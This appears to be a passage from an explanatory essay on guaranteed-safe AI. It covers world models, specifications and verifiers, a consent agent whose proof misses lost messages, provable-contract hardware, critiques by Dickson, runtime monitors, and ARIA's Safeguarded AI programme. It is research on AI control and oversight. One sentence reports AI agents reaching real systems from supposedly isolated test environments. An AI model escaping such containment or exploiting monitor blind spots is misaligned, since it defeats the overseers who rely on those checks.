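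*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general approach to AI safety in which an environment model is a central part. AI systems would come with a quantified guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, that follows from a mathematical description of how the system affects the world.

### A question that nobody receives

The consent agent, which must ask a person before deleting files, shows why such a description matters. Suppose a mail server silently drops the agent's question. The agent moves from Request to Wait2, receives no reply and moves to Act. In the formal model Wait comes before Act, so the run obeys the asking rule and the proof remains correct, even though the person never saw the question.

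The five-state model has no state for this failure, but a developer can add one called Lost, in which the agent has sent the question but the person has not received it. Request can now lead to Lost, and Lost leads to Act or Stop, because the agent cannot tell Lost from an ordinary wait and can make the same choices in both. The rule also needs a more exact label than Wait, which describes what the agent is doing and is therefore also true in Lost. A new label, Received, is true only in Wait2 and Wait1.

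| Rule | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ¬((¬Wait) U Act) | never delete before sending a question | holds |
| ¬((¬Received) U Act) | never delete before the person receives a question | fails: Request, Lost, Act, Act, … |

The developer can repair the agent by making it wait for a delivery receipt before it deletes anything. No receipt arrives in the Lost state, so the transition from Lost to Act disappears and the new rule holds. The certificate grows from {Request} to {Request, Lost, Stop}, which passes the same three checks with Received in place of Wait.

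The repair adds the assumption that a receipt arrives only if the person has received the question. A server might issue receipts for messages that nobody opens, or the mailbox might belong to someone who has left the company. The developer could require a reply instead of a receipt. Requiring the reply to be "yes" would also fix the earlier problem that the rule ignores the person's answer. The proof would then depend on the reply coming from the right person and the agent understanding it. These assumptions are safer, but the model checker still can't test them.

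Rules about what must eventually happen need a different kind of assumption. If the agent resends lost questions instead of giving up, Lost leads back to Request, and the model allows a run that alternates between Request and Lost forever. To prove that the agent finishes, the developer has to assume that the network does not lose every message.

Zero-knowledge model checking leaves this problem partly visible. A company with the unrepaired agent could commit to a model in which Request never leads to Lost, and the proof would succeed. However, in Berrang and colleagues' scheme, the regulator works out from the public certificate which transitions must be missing. For the unrepaired agent, any valid certificate shows that the transition from Request to Lost is missing. A regulator who knows that messages sometimes get lost can reject the certificate without seeing the agent. The regulator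 can also notice if the company leaves out Lost altogether, because the list of states is public.

Such errors also occur in practice. In several security tests in 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems from environments that the testers had assumed were isolated.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with three parts. The world model describes the effects of the system's outputs. The safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, including how much risk society will tolerate. Ideally, this specification comes from collective deliberation. The verifier produces the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

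The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also be conservative, which means leaving out nothing that can happen, even if it then allows some things that cannot. The consent agent's first model did not meet this requirement.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table lists a selection, with each level in brackets.

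| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained black-box simulator (1) | causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | no model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification | human judges' intuitions (1) | logic at the top, with neural networks standing for some human concepts (4) | everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
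| Verifier | improvised tests (1) | a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever (6) | a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least level 8, which can stop after a finite time and report how much it has not covered. The search of the consent agent easily meets that standard. The agent's rule would be level 3 on the specification scale, the level for handwritten rules about limited properties.

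The top level for world models is easier to reach than it sounds when the rule depends little on the world. The rule "Never delete before sending a question" holds whatever the mail server does, provided the software runs as written. A proof that a neural network is robust needs no world model either, because it concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. But the rule "Never delete before the person receives a question" needs a model of delivery, and rules about harm usually need a world model because harm is an outcome.

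The grading is less clear for handwritten models. Dalrymple and colleagues place them at level 4 or 5, but they define level 4 as requiring a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Nobody has derived a mail server's behaviour from physics, so the repaired consent agent's world model would reach level 3 at best. A system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

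### "The only path"

A year before they co-authored Dalrymple's paper, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made much stronger claims in *Provably safe systems*. They argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They also claimed that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems.

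Their plan depends on hardware that checks a proof before it acts. A DNA synthesiser would not make anything and a drone would not fly without a proof of safety, and a graphics processor would run only certified programs. They call such a safeguard a provable contract, and it could check zero-knowledge proofs, among other things. A powerful AI could write the program and search for its proof, but not write the checker. People would not have to trust the AI, because even a very intelligent system cannot prove something false to a sound checker.

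Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to justify the word "only" in the title of their paper, "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI". The theorem states that a sentence has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a malicious AGI may find it.

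For a finite formal model, this is right in principle, although the proof may be far too long to find. But proving a property does not guarantee safety in the real world. The original asking rule had a proof, yet a lost email was enough to defeat its purpose. Gödel's theorem connects proofs with axioms, but someone still has to check whether the axioms describe the mail server accurately.

### Harm, people and starting conditions

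Formal verification researchers had pointed out these difficulties long before. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, listed environment modelling and formal specification among five main challenges. Seshia is also one of Dalrymple's co-authors. *VERIFAI* (2019) gives the example of city traffic, where designers may not know which people and robots will be near a self-driving car, let alone what they intend to do.

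Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that these challenges rule out strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He compares the proposal with the 2021 Mars landing of the Perseverance rover. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

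Harm is hard to define, even before anyone models its causes. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when presented out of context. A rule against false statements would allow the photograph, and a rule against misleading statements would have to describe what viewers will believe. A chatbot's developer also can't know whether a user will keep an answer private, post it online or put it in a political speech.

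His physical example is a machine that must prove a DNA sequence harmless. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

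Even a perfect simulator would need accurate starting data. Dickson cites a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. They propose to infer those facts from data and to treat the remaining uncertainty cautiously. Dickson objects that this is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling.

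### Narrower rules and looser models

Some of these objections disappear if the guarantee is narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. A synthesiser that compares each order with a fixed list of forbidden sequences doesn't need a simulation of the body, but it would not stop a dangerous sequence missing from the list. The same paper describes a more ambitious example, in which an AI agent uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson's criticism applies fully to that example.

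Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult concept by stating the rule for the whole system. Nobody can write an exact formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anything" is much easier to state. *VERIFAI* tests perception software this way, by its effect on the whole vehicle.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling human behaviour with nondeterminism instead of trying to predict it. The world model contains a set of actions a person might take, without probabilities, and the verifier checks the rule against all of them, much as the workflow checkers allow for any answer from a language model. The model can handle uncertain starting conditions the same way. For example, if nobody knows whether a user has switched off notifications, it can include both possibilities as starting states.

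The set still has to exclude some possibilities, or little can be proved. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a pedestrian may step out at any distance, no proof can show that the car avoids a collision unless it drives very slowly. The developer therefore has to assume that nobody steps out within 14 metres, which is sometimes false.

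Persuasion is even harder to model. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows a reader to respond to any message in any way, every message might lead to harm, and a chatbot could satisfy the rule only by staying silent. Excluding some responses requires a theory of what people will not do, and nondeterminism was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary.

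Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This gives some reason for optimism, but a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose, whereas an attacker needs only one that works.

Crude models can still be useful for finding faults. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. That is good evidence for using simple models in development, but a guarantee would also have to account for the bug the simulation missed.

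### How likely the model is to be wrong

Dickson says that most advocates hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues asks for a quantified probability of harm instead. This describes the proposal accurately, but Tegmark and Omohundro do write of making harmful actions provably impossible.

The calculation in the 2024 paper is simple. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system obeys its rule for n steps in that model. The system then obeys the rule in the real world with probability at least

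(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 99.9 per cent for 1,000 steps, 90 per cent for 100,000 and 37 per cent for a million.

The proof does not supply ε. A developer who estimates it from independent observations needs about three million of them, with no errors, to show with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most one in a million. The calculation is the same as for the payment agent's tests. The observations also have to resemble the conditions after deployment. The result combines a proof about the system with a statistical estimate about the world, and it can be no more reliable than the estimate.

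Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A tester who counts safe runs also assumes that future conditions will resemble the test, often without stating it. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell to less than 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. This is a strong argument for modelling, but those engineers reduced the risk without proving that any bridge could never fall, which fits Dickson's view that such methods produce estimates.

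### Monitoring the assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a runtime monitor for the world model, as Bremner and colleagues did for their robot, and a simpler backup system that takes over if the model appears to be wrong. The consent agent's backup could just stop the agent. A self-driving car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe place, because switching off the controller on a motorway would be dangerous. Developers can also limit a guarantee to a fixed period, after which the system must pass a new check or shut down safely.

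A conditional guarantee applies only if its assumptions hold, and monitoring tests those assumptions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* drew the objection that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee, but that would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

The monitor can test only what it can observe, and sometimes it can observe a fault only after the damage is done. Suppose 40 per cent of people normally answer the consent agent within an hour. Twenty questions in a row would go unanswered by chance about once in 27,000 sequences, so such a run would be reasonable evidence that messages were getting lost. A single unanswered question, however, is almost no evidence of this. If the agent deletes files after an hour without a reply, it could delete twenty people's files before the monitor raises an alarm. Requiring a receipt prevents this for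 ordinary lost messages, and a monitor is then more useful for detecting that the receipts have become unreliable.

### What ARIA's programme has built

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also part-funded zero-knowledge model checking. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical safety guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

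That aim has changed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped a planned strand of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann has replaced him as director, though he remains a technical adviser. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she says that £18 million moved from the machine-learning strand to tools for modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

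ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, although the first-round projects continue to their planned end. One studies the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the project's team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and begun work with industrial partners. The page describes no system operating under a quantified guarantee. The programme's main product is an open-source toolkit meant to let AI agents write models and proofs that people can audit. It was still being built in mid-2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

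The programme has moved into cybersecurity, where proofs have already worked and where its critics expect them to help. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety research. ARIA has backed eight new projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices.

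Software still has an environment, including the processor and the attacker, but engineers can describe a processor far more exactly than a pedestrian. Ammann's thesis retains the broader ambition as a research question. It calls for tools that compare incoming observations with the environment model, and for ways to let a regulator check a proof without seeing confidential information. She names zero-knowledge proofs as a starting point, but says that more work is needed to adapt them to this scale and to show that a proof applies to the system in question.
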